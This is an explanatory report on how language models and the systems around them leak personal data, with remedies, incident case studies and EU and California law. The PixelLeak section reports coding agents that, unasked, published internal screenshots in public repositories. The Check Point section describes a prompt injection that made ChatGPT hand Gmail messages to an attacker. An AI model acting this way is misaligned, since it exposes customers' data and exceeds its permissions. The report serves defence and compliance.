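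Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that the retailer trained on Marta's record, which is odds of 1 to 99. With ε = 2 and δ = 0, nothing the attacker learns from the model can multiply those odds by more than e², or about 7.39. The new odds are at most 7.39 to 99, a probability of 7.39/106.39, or about 6.9%. Without such a limit, the attacker's belief could rise to near certainty. The same ε is less reassuring if the attacker starts at 50%, since the belief could reach 88%.

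The usual way to achieve differential privacy is a training method called DP-SGD. At each step, the algorithm calculates how each example would change the parameters, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The noise hides the effect of any single example, but it also makes rare examples harder to learn from. The privacy guarantee does not cover general patterns. If the model learns that people who buy a certain kettle tend to return it, that pattern can be applied to any buyer, whether or not their record was in the training data.

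*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, but it protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person. The guarantee weakens quickly for someone whose details appear in several sequences, because the values of ε add up. If the tiny δ is ignored, an attacker's confidence that the person's details were in the training data could rise from 1% to 36% with two sequences and 80% with three. The developers also sampled some documents up to seven times and treated each copy as a separate unit.

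Those are worst cases. In practice, when the developers prompted the model with passages from about a million training samples, they detected no memorisation, even counting near matches. Every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy showed some. However, the test checked for 50-token continuations, so it wouldn't have caught a lone phone number.

The loss in quality was large. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and with GPT-2, from 2019.

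| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's older design and training recipe rather than from privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found VaultGemma less accurate when it wrote about factual topics. Its average factual accuracy score on science was 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. Limiting how much real detail a model reveals may therefore also lead it to invent more false details.

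A company can instead apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning. This protects its own customers but not the people in the vendor's original training data. In the hospital study, this method cut one measure of leakage by more than 60%, though training was unstable. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the method suppressed memorisation only at settings that removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

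Their own method, TRAP, targets memorisation more narrowly. It trains a reference model on half of the data and then the real model on the other half, with a penalty whenever the real model gives a token a higher probability than the reference model does. General patterns appear in both halves, so they go largely unpenalised, but Marta's number appears in only one, so the penalty discourages the real model from memorising it. In the experiment with 20 secrets, TRAP reduced memorisation to nearly the level of an untrained model with almost no loss of performance. Unlike differential privacy, it offers no mathematical guarantee, and nobody has yet tested it against an attacker who adapts to it.

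### Removing duplicates, filtering answers and unlearning

Deduplication, which removes repeated passages before training, requires few resources and suits support emails well. Each reply in a thread usually quotes the earlier ones, so a phone number from the first message may appear ten times. Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect in booking conversations, where each turn repeated all the earlier details, and they suggest training on each dialogue as a whole. But deduplication can't protect a number that appears only once, and if training makes five passes over the data, the model is still trained on that number five times.

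An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it. In the book experiments, refusals stopped GPT-4.1 at the end of the first chapter, while other models often continued for hundreds of requests without interruption. Personal data is harder to filter than a known book. Software can recognise phone numbers by their format, but as with order details, it has to check whose they are. It could also miss a number that the model spells out in words. Names have no fixed format. A filter also doesn't help once somebody has a copy of the model.

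Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain records. Retraining from scratch without those records does this reliably, but it is far too expensive for a large model if people keep asking for deletion. Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead. One of them, UnDial, takes the model's own predictions, lowers the probabilities of the unwanted words, and trains the model to match the result.

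Szep and colleagues found that UnDial, an unlearning method, generally balanced privacy and performance more consistently than differential privacy did. But the names they tried to extract were not the ones they had trained the model to forget. Their test therefore measured whether unlearning made the model less likely to reveal names in general, whereas a customer who asks for deletion wants to know that her own name is gone.

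A model can also retain material it seems to have forgotten. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, cited in *PrivUn* (2026), found that storing an "unlearned" model's parameters less precisely, a routine way to save memory, could restore much of the supposedly forgotten material. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists guarantees of forgetting among the unsolved problems and calls current methods immature.

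The retailer can check a deletion by testing whether the model still assigns a higher probability to Marta's real number than to decoys. If it does, unlearning has failed. If it doesn't, the model may still have memorised the number and could reveal it in response to a different prompt. For its own fine-tuning, the retailer can avoid approximate unlearning by deleting Marta's messages from the training set and training a new adapter on the unchanged original model. This is more reliable and costs little enough to repeat every month. It removes her data from the part of the model the retailer trained, but only the vendor can deal with any information about her in its own training data.

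## Leaks from the systems around the model

Even after the retailer retrains its adapter without Marta Lindqvist's messages, copies remain in the support mailbox, the assistant's logs and perhaps a vendor's servers. A thief who can open one of those copies does not need to trick the model or extract anything from its parameters. Stolen credentials and missing permission checks caused database leaks long before companies used language models, and they now also cause leaks from chat logs and the tools that assistants connect to.

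The word "leak" can mean that criminals copied the records, that strangers could have opened them but there is no sign that any did, or that researchers showed only that a theft was possible.

| Incident | When | Size | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | 8 to at least 18 August 2025 | More than 700 organisations potentially affected | Criminals took it |
| McHire | Reported 30 June 2025 | Up to 64 million applicants' chats | Exposed; researchers viewed a handful |
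| Asana's AI connector | May to 4 June 2025 | About 1,000 customers | Exposed to other customers |
| Coding agents' screenshots | Reported 29 September 2026 | More than 13,000 images from 343 firms | Exposed on public pages |
| ChatGPT's shared package service | Reported September 2026 | No victims reported | Researchers demonstrated a theft |
| ChatGPT's shared links | Fixed 26 October 2026 | No victims reported | Researchers demonstrated a theft |

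### Stolen tokens and hostile updates

Drift, a Salesloft product, is an AI chat agent that talks to potential buyers on a company's website. Many companies connected it to their customer records in Salesforce. To allow this, Salesforce issues an OAuth token, a string of characters that Drift uses instead of a password. Anyone who copies the token can generally use it until it expires or someone revokes it.

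In August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. According to Google's investigation, reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attackers first counted the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in each company's records, then copied them. One query could return up to 10,000 support cases. The attackers then searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys, which Google believes were their main aim. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google later found that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

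A Google analyst told CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Security Point Break (2026) reports that one victim, the security company Zscaler, said nobody had directly compromised its own infrastructure. There is no public count of the people in the stolen records. Many were probably business contacts, since Drift is a sales tool, but support cases can contain anything a customer wrote when reporting a problem.

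The theft worked without anyone misleading Drift's chatbot, and it would have worked just as well against a connected calendar. The AI mattered only because it gave hundreds of companies a reason to let an outside vendor hold an access token for their customer records. The retailer's redesigned assistant would also be vulnerable, because a thief with a token for the whole database can bypass the tool that returns only one customer's orders. Tokens therefore need narrow permissions and should expire quickly, and someone has to keep a list of the ones vendors hold.

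A theft like Drift's is a supply-chain compromise, in which attackers reach a company through a product or supplier it relies on. Software packages and plug-ins carry the same risk, even after a company has checked them. For example, Docker Sandboxes gives coding agents an isolated place to work. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), Docker fixed a flaw that could have let a malicious update to an approved third-party agent kit send developers' API keys to an attacker. These keys are passwords for software, so a stolen key can help an attacker reach customer records. A company can limit this risk by reviewing each update as it would new software and installing only the exact version it reviewed.

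### Records that anyone could open

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, where Olivia, a chatbot supplied by Paradox.ai, asks applicants for their contact details and the shifts they can work. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh, describes how security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry first tried prompt injection on Olivia. It failed, apparently because the bot could give only preset replies. They then found a login page for Paradox staff and entered 123456 as both username and password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant.

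While looking at their own test application, Carroll and Curry noticed that the software fetched it by a serial number, about 64.2 million. They requested a lower number and received another applicant's details. The server had not checked whether their account was allowed to see the record, a flaw known as an insecure direct object reference. Each record included a name, email address, phone number and address, along with a token that let the holder log in as the applicant. Carroll and Curry reported the problem on 30 June 2025. The password stopped working within two hours, and Paradox confirmed the next day that it had fixed everything.

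The widely quoted figure of 64 million matches that serial number, so it is probably an upper estimate of the number of people, because someone who applied twice may have two numbers and test entries have numbers too. Paradox also objected that the system held chats rather than job applications. In a statement quoted by Krebs on Security (2025), the company said that the researchers viewed and downloaded five chats with candidates' information, and that its records show no other outsider using the account. Nobody had logged in to the account since 2019, and the company's annual security tests had missed it.

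Krebs on Security also found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox developer's personal device in June 2025, including a seven-digit password the developer had used for several large clients' accounts. Paradox said few of the passwords still worked. There is no public evidence that criminals used them to take applicants' records.

Some companies leave databases open to the internet without a password. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found one belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats. Chat logs can reveal more than an ordinary customer database, because people type things into a chat window that no company would ask for on a form.

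Users can also publish their own chats by mistake. Anyone with a shared link can open the chat, and a search engine may list the page if the site allows it. In July 2025 the magazine *Fast Company* found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. The users had ticked a box that made their chats discoverable, but some chats were so personal that their users had probably misunderstood the option. OpenAI removed it within days.

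### Search that ignores permissions

Suppose the retailer gives its employees an internal assistant that can search all company files. To make searching fast, the software copies the text of each file into an index in advance. If it doesn't also copy the list of people who may open each file, a warehouse worker who asks about sick pay may get a summary of a colleague's medical note, even though the model handled the passages it received correctly.

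The reliable remedy is to check the employee's current permissions at every search and remove forbidden files before they reach the model. If the index updates its copy of the permissions only at midnight, someone who loses access to a file at noon can still read it through the assistant for another twelve hours.

Checking permissions doesn't help if the permissions themselves are too broad. A salary file mistakenly made accessible to everyone can sit unnoticed in an obscure folder for years, until an AI assistant finds it for anyone who asks about pay. Attackers already benefit from such mistakes. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 83% of incidents in which intruders gained extra privileges involved no software vulnerability, and lists excessive permissions and incorrect settings as common causes.

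The closest well-documented case involved permissions between companies rather than between colleagues. In May 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, introduced a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to other software. On 4 June it found a bug that could show one organisation's data to users in another, and took the server offline. According to UpGuard (2025), no outside attack caused the problem. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reported that the bug had been there for about a month. Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, and the data at risk included task details, comments and uploaded files, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). Asana told customers that the bug "could have potentially exposed" their information, which does not establish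 whether anyone read it.

### Agents and employees who send data outside

Developers often ask a coding agent to change a page and attach screenshots so that colleagues can compare the old and new versions. On GitHub, a site where companies store and review code, people could attach images through a web browser, but agents could not because they work with text commands. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published on 29 September 2026, describes how many agents got round this by putting the images in a public repository, where anyone could download them. The researchers found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. Corvin (2026) puts the exact number at 343 in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*.

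Glow reproduced the behaviour with Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5. The agent worked out that images stored in the private repository would appear broken to reviewers, so it created a public repository. Nobody had attacked the agent or asked it to publish anything. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents adopted the practice within a week, saved it as a reusable skill and uploaded over a thousand images and recordings.

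Company security teams had little chance of noticing the images. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username rather than the company's, and automatic scanners for leaked data tend to check text but not images. Developers at about a third of the organisations were running gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots. At several large firms, the agent had found the tool by itself.

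Glow sells security software for AI on employees' computers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but others can check public images more easily than most vendors' claims. Many of the images showed unreleased features. Some also exposed customer information, including a utility company's billing records and a withdrawal screen naming a financial firm's institutional client. Glow doesn't say how many people were affected, so the 13,000 images can't be compared with McHire's 64 million chats. The retailer can avoid most of this danger by using invented customers in its test screens and denying its agents permission to create public repositories.

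Employees also leak data when they paste it into AI tools their company has not approved, a practice often called shadow AI. In October 2025, the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia disclosed that a contractor had uploaded to ChatGPT a spreadsheet with more than 12,000 rows about applicants to a flood-recovery programme. The upload took place in March 2025. The authority estimated that up to 3,000 people might be affected, but had no evidence that the information had become public. A person with permission to open a file can usually copy it too, so this kind of leak doesn't require a break-in.

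Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not", and that 67% of users reach AI services through non-corporate accounts, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), which quotes the study. If those are the same users, about 30% of employees use AI at work through an account their employer doesn't control. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says that employee use of unapproved shadow AI tripled to 45%, but the study's 45% includes authorized use.

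Neither percentage measures how often customer data leaves the company. Employees submitted source code more often than any other material. For the retailer, the number of support emails that staff paste into such tools matters more than the number of staff who use them. Staff will probably paste fewer emails into them if the company offers an approved tool that does the same job.

### Flaws that researchers demonstrated in ChatGPT

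ChatGPT runs code in a container, a workspace isolated from other users' containers. In September 2026 Check Point Research showed a way around this isolation. All the containers could reach the same internal service, which supplied software packages and let containers attach notes to them. One account's container could read notes that another account's container had written, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

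That gave the attacker a hidden mailbox, but the victim's agent still had to check it. The attacker used a malicious prompt or a shared conversation to tell the agent to check the notes. In the demonstration, ChatGPT followed the instructions in the notes, retrieved email from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it for the attacker while answering an ordinary question. According to *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026), OpenAI has shut down the service. The flaw is hard to classify as either an ordinary failure or an attack on the model because the attack needed both a gap in isolation and a prompt injection.

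A second flaw in ChatGPT could expose conversations without any action by the model at the moment of theft. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes a shared conversation that ran the attacker's code in the browser of any signed-in user who opened it. ChatGPT can display small web pages inside a chat and normally keeps them in a restricted frame, but Goyal's team found a way out. Once outside the frame, the code could list the victim's conversations, read private ones and send their contents elsewhere. OpenAI fixed the problem on 26 October 2026 and paid a $5,000 reward, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, considered a bit low for such a serious flaw.

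### Have ordinary failures exposed more data than attacks on models?

The public record supports the claim that ordinary security failures have exposed more consumer data than attacks on AI models, even when only AI systems are counted. Including every stolen database would make the difference much larger but reveal little about AI. McHire exposed tens of millions of chats through a weak password and a missing check, and the Drift thieves took data with stolen tokens. By contrast, researchers found the EchoLeak and SalesBleed flaws, and criminals are not known to have stolen data through either. The evidence is weaker for data that criminals took, because it rests largely on Drift and nobody has published how many consumers were in those records.

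Known incidents are also a biased sample. The Drift attackers deleted their query jobs, but Salesforce's logs still showed which data they had requested. A hijacked assistant's queries can look like normal work because it uses access it already has. Olivia's resistance to injection is not very reassuring either, since a bot with preset replies has few ways to do harm. As companies give agents wider access, attacks on models could expose far more than they have so far. A retailer should still begin with passwords, tokens and permission checks, which cost little to fix and have already failed on a large scale.

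Surveys might correct some of this bias, since a company may admit to a researcher what it would not announce. IBM (2025) found that 13% of the organisations in its yearly breach study reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% did not know whether they had had one. About 60% of the AI incidents compromised data. According to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, the most common cause was a supply-chain compromise, which fits the Drift case.

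IBM's 2026 report covers 602 organisations in 17 industries that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (Baker Donelson, *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 2026). Because it includes only breached organisations, it can't be used to estimate how likely the retailer is to suffer a breach. Joos reports in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (2026) that incidents rarely began with the model. In about one in five affected companies, the breach came through a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service. That supports the claim about ordinary failures, but it doesn't explain most of the entry points.

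IBM's best-known figure is that 92% of the companies with an AI incident lacked adequate access controls for AI. Without the rate among companies that had no AI incident, this figure can't show whether such controls work. If that rate were also 92%, the comparison would show no benefit. *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches* (Callahan, 2026) reports that shadow AI incidents rose from 20% to 43% of all security breaches, but these percentages describe IBM's sample and don't establish how much customer data each incident exposed.

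Verizon has a much larger collection, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that attackers entered through software flaws in 31% of breaches and with stolen credentials in 13%. Third parties were involved in 48%, which overlaps with the other two figures because it measures whose systems played a part, not how attackers got in. These numbers are good evidence that old methods still work. They can't show which methods expose the most consumer data, because a breach of ten records counts as much as one of ten million. The data also come from 2025, before companies had this year's more capable agents.

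In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues classified 2,130 vulnerabilities from 2025 in the public catalogue as AI-related, or 4.42% of the year's total. That was 34.6% more than in 2024, while the whole catalogue grew by 17.9%. But 51.4% of the AI-related flaws since 2018 concern graphics processors and other hardware, which have little to do with a retailer's chat logs. The count can also rise because people look harder for flaws, as it did in 2021 when Google audited its own machine-learning software.

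Only 664 of the catalogue's 6,086 AI-related entries since 2018 record the type of weakness. The most common type, with 62 entries, was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run code in someone else's browser, as Goyal's team did. Missing authorisation, the kind of mistake behind McHire, had 28. Familiar web flaws are therefore common in AI products. The catalogue is a poor place to look for prompt injection, however, because it lists faults in particular products, and a language model's general tendency to follow misplaced instructions is hard to record as a fault that a software update can fix.

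## Whether an AI model contains personal data in law

Marta Lindqvist can ask the retailer to delete her emails, order history and chat logs, which are undisputedly personal data. Whether she can also make demands about the model the retailer fine-tuned on her emails depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. If it does, the retailer needs a legal basis even to store the model. Otherwise, the GDPR applies to what goes into the model and what comes out, but not to its parameters.

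### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that a model contains personal data has three premises:

1. The developer trained the model on personal data.
2. Someone can get some of that data back out by means reasonably likely to be used.
3. If someone can get information about a person out of a file by such means, the file contains that information, whatever form it takes there.

The model therefore contains personal data. The phrase "means reasonably likely to be used" comes from Recital 26, in the GDPR's explanatory introduction, where it is part of the test for whether a person is identifiable. The test takes into account the cost and time needed to identify the person and the technology available.

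The retailer trained on customers' emails, so the first premise holds. Whether anyone can extract the data is a factual question, and the answer varies by model. For example, researchers extracted most of a novel from one commercial model but detected no memorised passages in VaultGemma. Whether extractable information counts as being in the model is a legal question on which regulators have disagreed.

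A model that can reproduce Marta's phone number and nobody else's contains personal data about Marta, but it contains no other customer's data to delete.

### The European test

The EU's privacy regulators adopted their common position in December 2024, after a request from the Irish authority. In EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board accepts that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even in a form only a machine can read. A model trained on personal data is therefore not automatically anonymous. It is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for any person whose data the developer used:

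- that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- that someone obtains the data through queries, intentionally or not.

Direct extraction means taking personal data from the model itself, with little or no use of the chat window. An output filter therefore protects only against extraction through queries. Some models cannot count as anonymous because their purpose is to reproduce personal data, such as a model fine-tuned to mimic a particular person's voice.

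The board gives no number for "insignificant". It cites a 2016 ruling on website visitors' IP addresses, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated the risk as insignificant if identification was illegal or took disproportionate time, cost and labour. An average over all customers is not enough, because the test applies to each person. Small individual risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 customers has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance that an attacker recovers her phone number, the chance that at least one number leaks is 63%. In practice the risk varies between customers, so the retailer would need to test the most unusual records as well as a random sample.

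A company that claims its model contains no personal data has to prove it. The EDPB tells regulators to look at how the company selected and filtered the data, whether it used differential privacy, and how the model held up against attacks such as membership inference and inversion. Passing those tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tried. A model open to the public may need more testing than one that only employees can use. If the company's documents don't convince the regulator, it can find that the company breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

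### Hamburg's objection

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper that Hamburg's data protection authority published five months before the board's opinion, rejects the third premise. It argues that a language model stores no personal data, so keeping one is not "processing" under the GDPR. The model holds relationships between fragments of words, and Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) quotes the authority's finding that this "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals". The GDPR still covers the data people enter and the answers they receive.

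This describes most training data well, since a model with a fraction of a bit of capacity per token can't keep a copy of all the text it was trained on. But if a model completes Marta's name with her real ten-digit number, its parameters must connect the two, even if no single parameter does. Similarly, a paper file can be personal data even though no single letter in it is. Hamburg's view therefore seems hard to defend for records that a model has memorised.

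The law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data*. It treats the prompt as the means of identification and asks, for each application, whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt. This approach fits the evidence better than a blanket rule, since some memorised text appears only after a long and exact prompt. It also means that the same model file could contain personal data when one company holds it but not when another does.

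### California's answer

California settled much of this question with AB 1008, which has been in force since 1 January 2025. It amended the CCPA to clarify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed and encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The compressed-file example answers part of Hamburg's argument, because a name in a compressed file is also unreadable until software unpacks it.

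In August 2024 Bloomberg Tax identified a possible split between the American and European approaches. The board's opinion has since brought them closer, but the European test depends on how much effort it takes to get personal information out, which AB 1008 does not specify. AB 1008 also refers to systems rather than models. The retailer's assistant as a system can output personal information even if its model memorised nothing, because its database tool can look up a customer's address. The CCPA also excludes much publicly available information, so part of what a vendor's model learned from the web falls outside the law.

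### Who holds the data

The means of identifying someone depend on who holds the data. The Court of Justice considered this in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It pseudonymised the comments by replacing names with codes, then sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key.

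The court held that pseudonymised data remain personal data for an organisation that can link the codes to people, but may not be personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable way of doing so. The SRB still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, because that duty depends on what the collector knows when it collects the data. The case arose under the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

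Suppose the retailer replaces names with customer numbers before training, and the model later writes that customer 20417 burned her hand. The retailer can look up the number, so the output is personal data in its hands, but the vendor that hosts the model may be unable to identify anyone from it. If the model instead gives Marta's full name and mobile number, anyone can identify her, so the output is personal data in the vendor's hands too, regardless of the ruling.

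The retailer can also extract data more easily than a stranger, because it knows how customers' records begin. In the experiments on booking assistants, extraction became much more precise when the attacker already had part of a record. A vendor can't always rely on being unable to identify the people concerned, because the court has also held that data can become personal when a company passes them to someone who can identify those people. This could happen if the vendor publishes the model.

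### The retailer's fine-tuned model under each view

The table compares two versions of the retailer's model. The retailer trained the first on the raw emails. For the second, it replaced personal details in the emails with placeholders before training and tested the model for leakage afterwards.

| View | Raw emails | Placeholders and tests |
|---|---|---|
| EDPB | Probably personal data, since some details are likely to be extractable | Possibly anonymous, if the tests and records convince the regulator |
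| Hamburg DPA | Not personal data, though answers about customers are | The same |
| VISCHER | Depends on whether anyone is likely to enter the prompts that bring out details | Probably not personal data |
| AB 1008 | Personal information, if the system can output it | Still covers the assistant, which can look up orders |

The retailer should plan for the board's view, because regulators across the EU are supposed to take the utmost account of it. Labeling the second version anonymous merely because a program removed the names would be unwise, as a customer's description of an unusual accident may still identify her.

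### The changes proposed in the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person, even if someone else could. This resembles the SRB ruling but goes further, because the information would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. Under this definition, a vendor that could not identify anyone from its model could have published the model without treating it as personal data, even if some users could identify people from it.

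The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the proposed new definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. National governments in the Council of the EU deleted the definition in their first draft in February 2026. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

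On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed a negotiating position that keeps the current definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation. A paper from the Council of the EU describes a new Article 29a, which would move part of the test of reasonably likely means from the recitals into the binding text and have the EDPB issue an opinion on pseudonymised data. According to Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, a September draft also stated that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. That wording would put the central point of the SRB ruling into the GDPR.

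The Council also wants a new Article 88bis. It would let organisations rely on legitimate interest instead of consent when they process personal data to develop and operate AI (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Many developers already do this, but the practice is legally disputed.

The Austrian privacy group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). It objects that companies' interests would typically prevail over people's rights, even when those people were never customers or entered the data decades ago. It also considers the safeguards empty because they refer to duties that would apply anyway, and it expects large American companies to gain most because they hold the most data. The group's description of such processing as "automatically" lawful may be too strong. The proposed article refers to the existing ground of legitimate interest, which normally requires weighing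 the company's interest against the person's, and Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the right to object would remain. But if courts read the article as deciding that balance in advance, noyb's objection would be correct.

Supporters of the package argue that companies need clearer rules and lower costs. According to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission expects it to save 5 billion euros by 2029. A definition of personal data that depends on who holds the data also makes some sense, because a company that can't tell whose data it has can't easily answer that person's request. Some supporters of reform think the Council gave up too much. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), written in June about an earlier draft, argues that what remained of the reforms had largely moved into recitals and regulators'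 guidance, which aren't binding in the way the articles are.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament planned to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. That date looks doubtful, because the Swedish business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December in *Digital Omnibus* that talks in the Parliament had paused over a conflict within its largest group, the European People's Party. Even if the Council's text passes, it won't settle whether a language model contains personal data. Article 88bis could make it easier to justify keeping a model that does, but Marta's rights to see, correct and erase her data would still depend on whether the model contains it.

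### Access, correction and erasure

The GDPR gives Marta the right to a copy of her data, but a company can't list everything a model has memorised about one person. The retailer can search its training files, logs and database, which are personal data whether or not the model is, and it can test the model with her details. The vendor of the original model may not know that she exists. Article 11 exempts a company from most such requests if it can show that it can't identify the person, unless the person supplies information that lets it do so. A prompt that makes the model output Marta's phone number could be such information. The EDPB suggests that companies let people report these prompts, so that staff can reproduce the problem and try to remove the data.

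A false statement about a real person is also personal data. Suppose the assistant tells an employee that Marta owes 300 euros, although no record shows this debt. Marta can ask for a correction. Under the Hamburg data protection authority's position, people can seek correction of a system's output even if the model stores no personal data, as Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation* explains. The retailer can make the assistant take balances only from the accounts database and block the false claim. Blocking every answer about Marta would be simpler, but it would also block correct ones and might affect another customer with the same name.

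Removing the falsehood from the model is harder, because there may be no false record in the training data to delete. In 2025 a Norwegian man complained to his country's regulator that ChatGPT had falsely described him as the murderer of his children, alongside true details of his family. Under Hamburg's approach, stopping such output is enough. The EDPB counts inaccurate, statistically inferred information among the personal data that someone may extract from a model, so a filter might leave the false data in the model. Since nobody can reliably remove one falsehood from a large model, the best available remedy is probably to stop the output and check that it does not recur.

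Erasure is easier to enforce against the retailer than against its vendor. When a regulator finds an infringement, it can order a company to erase part of a dataset or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model, provided the order is proportionate. The EDPB says regulators may consider the harm to people, the technical and financial feasibility, and whether the company can retrain. A retailer that can replace its adapter in an afternoon would struggle to justify keeping Marta's data in it. A vendor that would have to repeat months of training has a stronger argument against erasure, particularly since current unlearning methods can't guarantee that they have removed her data from a model.

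### A model that someone else trained unlawfully

Suppose the vendor trained its model on posts from a patients' forum without a legal basis, and the retailer rents that model. If the posts can still be extracted from the model, the EDPB expects the retailer to have made an appropriate check before using the model. The retailer should ask where the data came from, whether they came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found the training unlawful. The check should be more thorough if the retailer's use creates greater risks for the people in the training data.

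A small retailer can't inspect a vendor's training data, so it must rely largely on the vendor's answers and on published decisions. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act requires a declaration that includes a statement of compliance with data protection law. Regulators may take the declaration into account, but it doesn't prove compliance. If the retailer relies on legitimate interest, any unlawful training also counts in the legitimate interest assessment, as do any filters that make a leak less likely.

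If the vendor can show that the finished model is anonymous, however, the GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, and the unlawful training doesn't make the retailer's use of it unlawful. The retailer still needs a legal basis for the emails it feeds in. This could reward a vendor that trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous, although regulators can still fine the vendor for the training or order it to erase data. National law may also be stricter. The EDPB cites an Italian provision that bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

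In Hamburg's view, a language model contains no personal data, so unlawful training never makes it unlawful to use the model. This view gives the retailer more certainty, but it lets the forum's members object only to the training and to what the system writes about them.

If a regulator orders the vendor to erase a hosted model, every company that rents the model loses it, so even a retailer that has checked carefully could lose its assistant. The retailer can reduce that risk by requiring the vendor to report any finding against it and by testing a second model in advance.

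## The duty to keep consumers' data secure

Even if the retailer's model contains no personal data, its order database, support mailbox and chat logs do. The GDPR requires "appropriate" security for this data, and American law mostly requires "reasonable" security. No general law in the EU or the United States lists the exact measures required, so whether the retailer has done enough depends on how large the risk was and what it would have cost to reduce it.

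### "Appropriate" security under the GDPR

Article 5 of the GDPR makes security one of the basic principles for handling personal data. A company must protect the data against unauthorised use and accidental loss, and be able to show that it does. Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, extends this duty to the planning stage. The retailer must build in safeguards when it decides how the assistant will work, and the default settings must limit the data the assistant uses to what is necessary for each purpose. If the assistant can search every customer's orders because nobody changed a default setting, the retailer is probably violating Article 25, even if nobody ever attacks the assistant.

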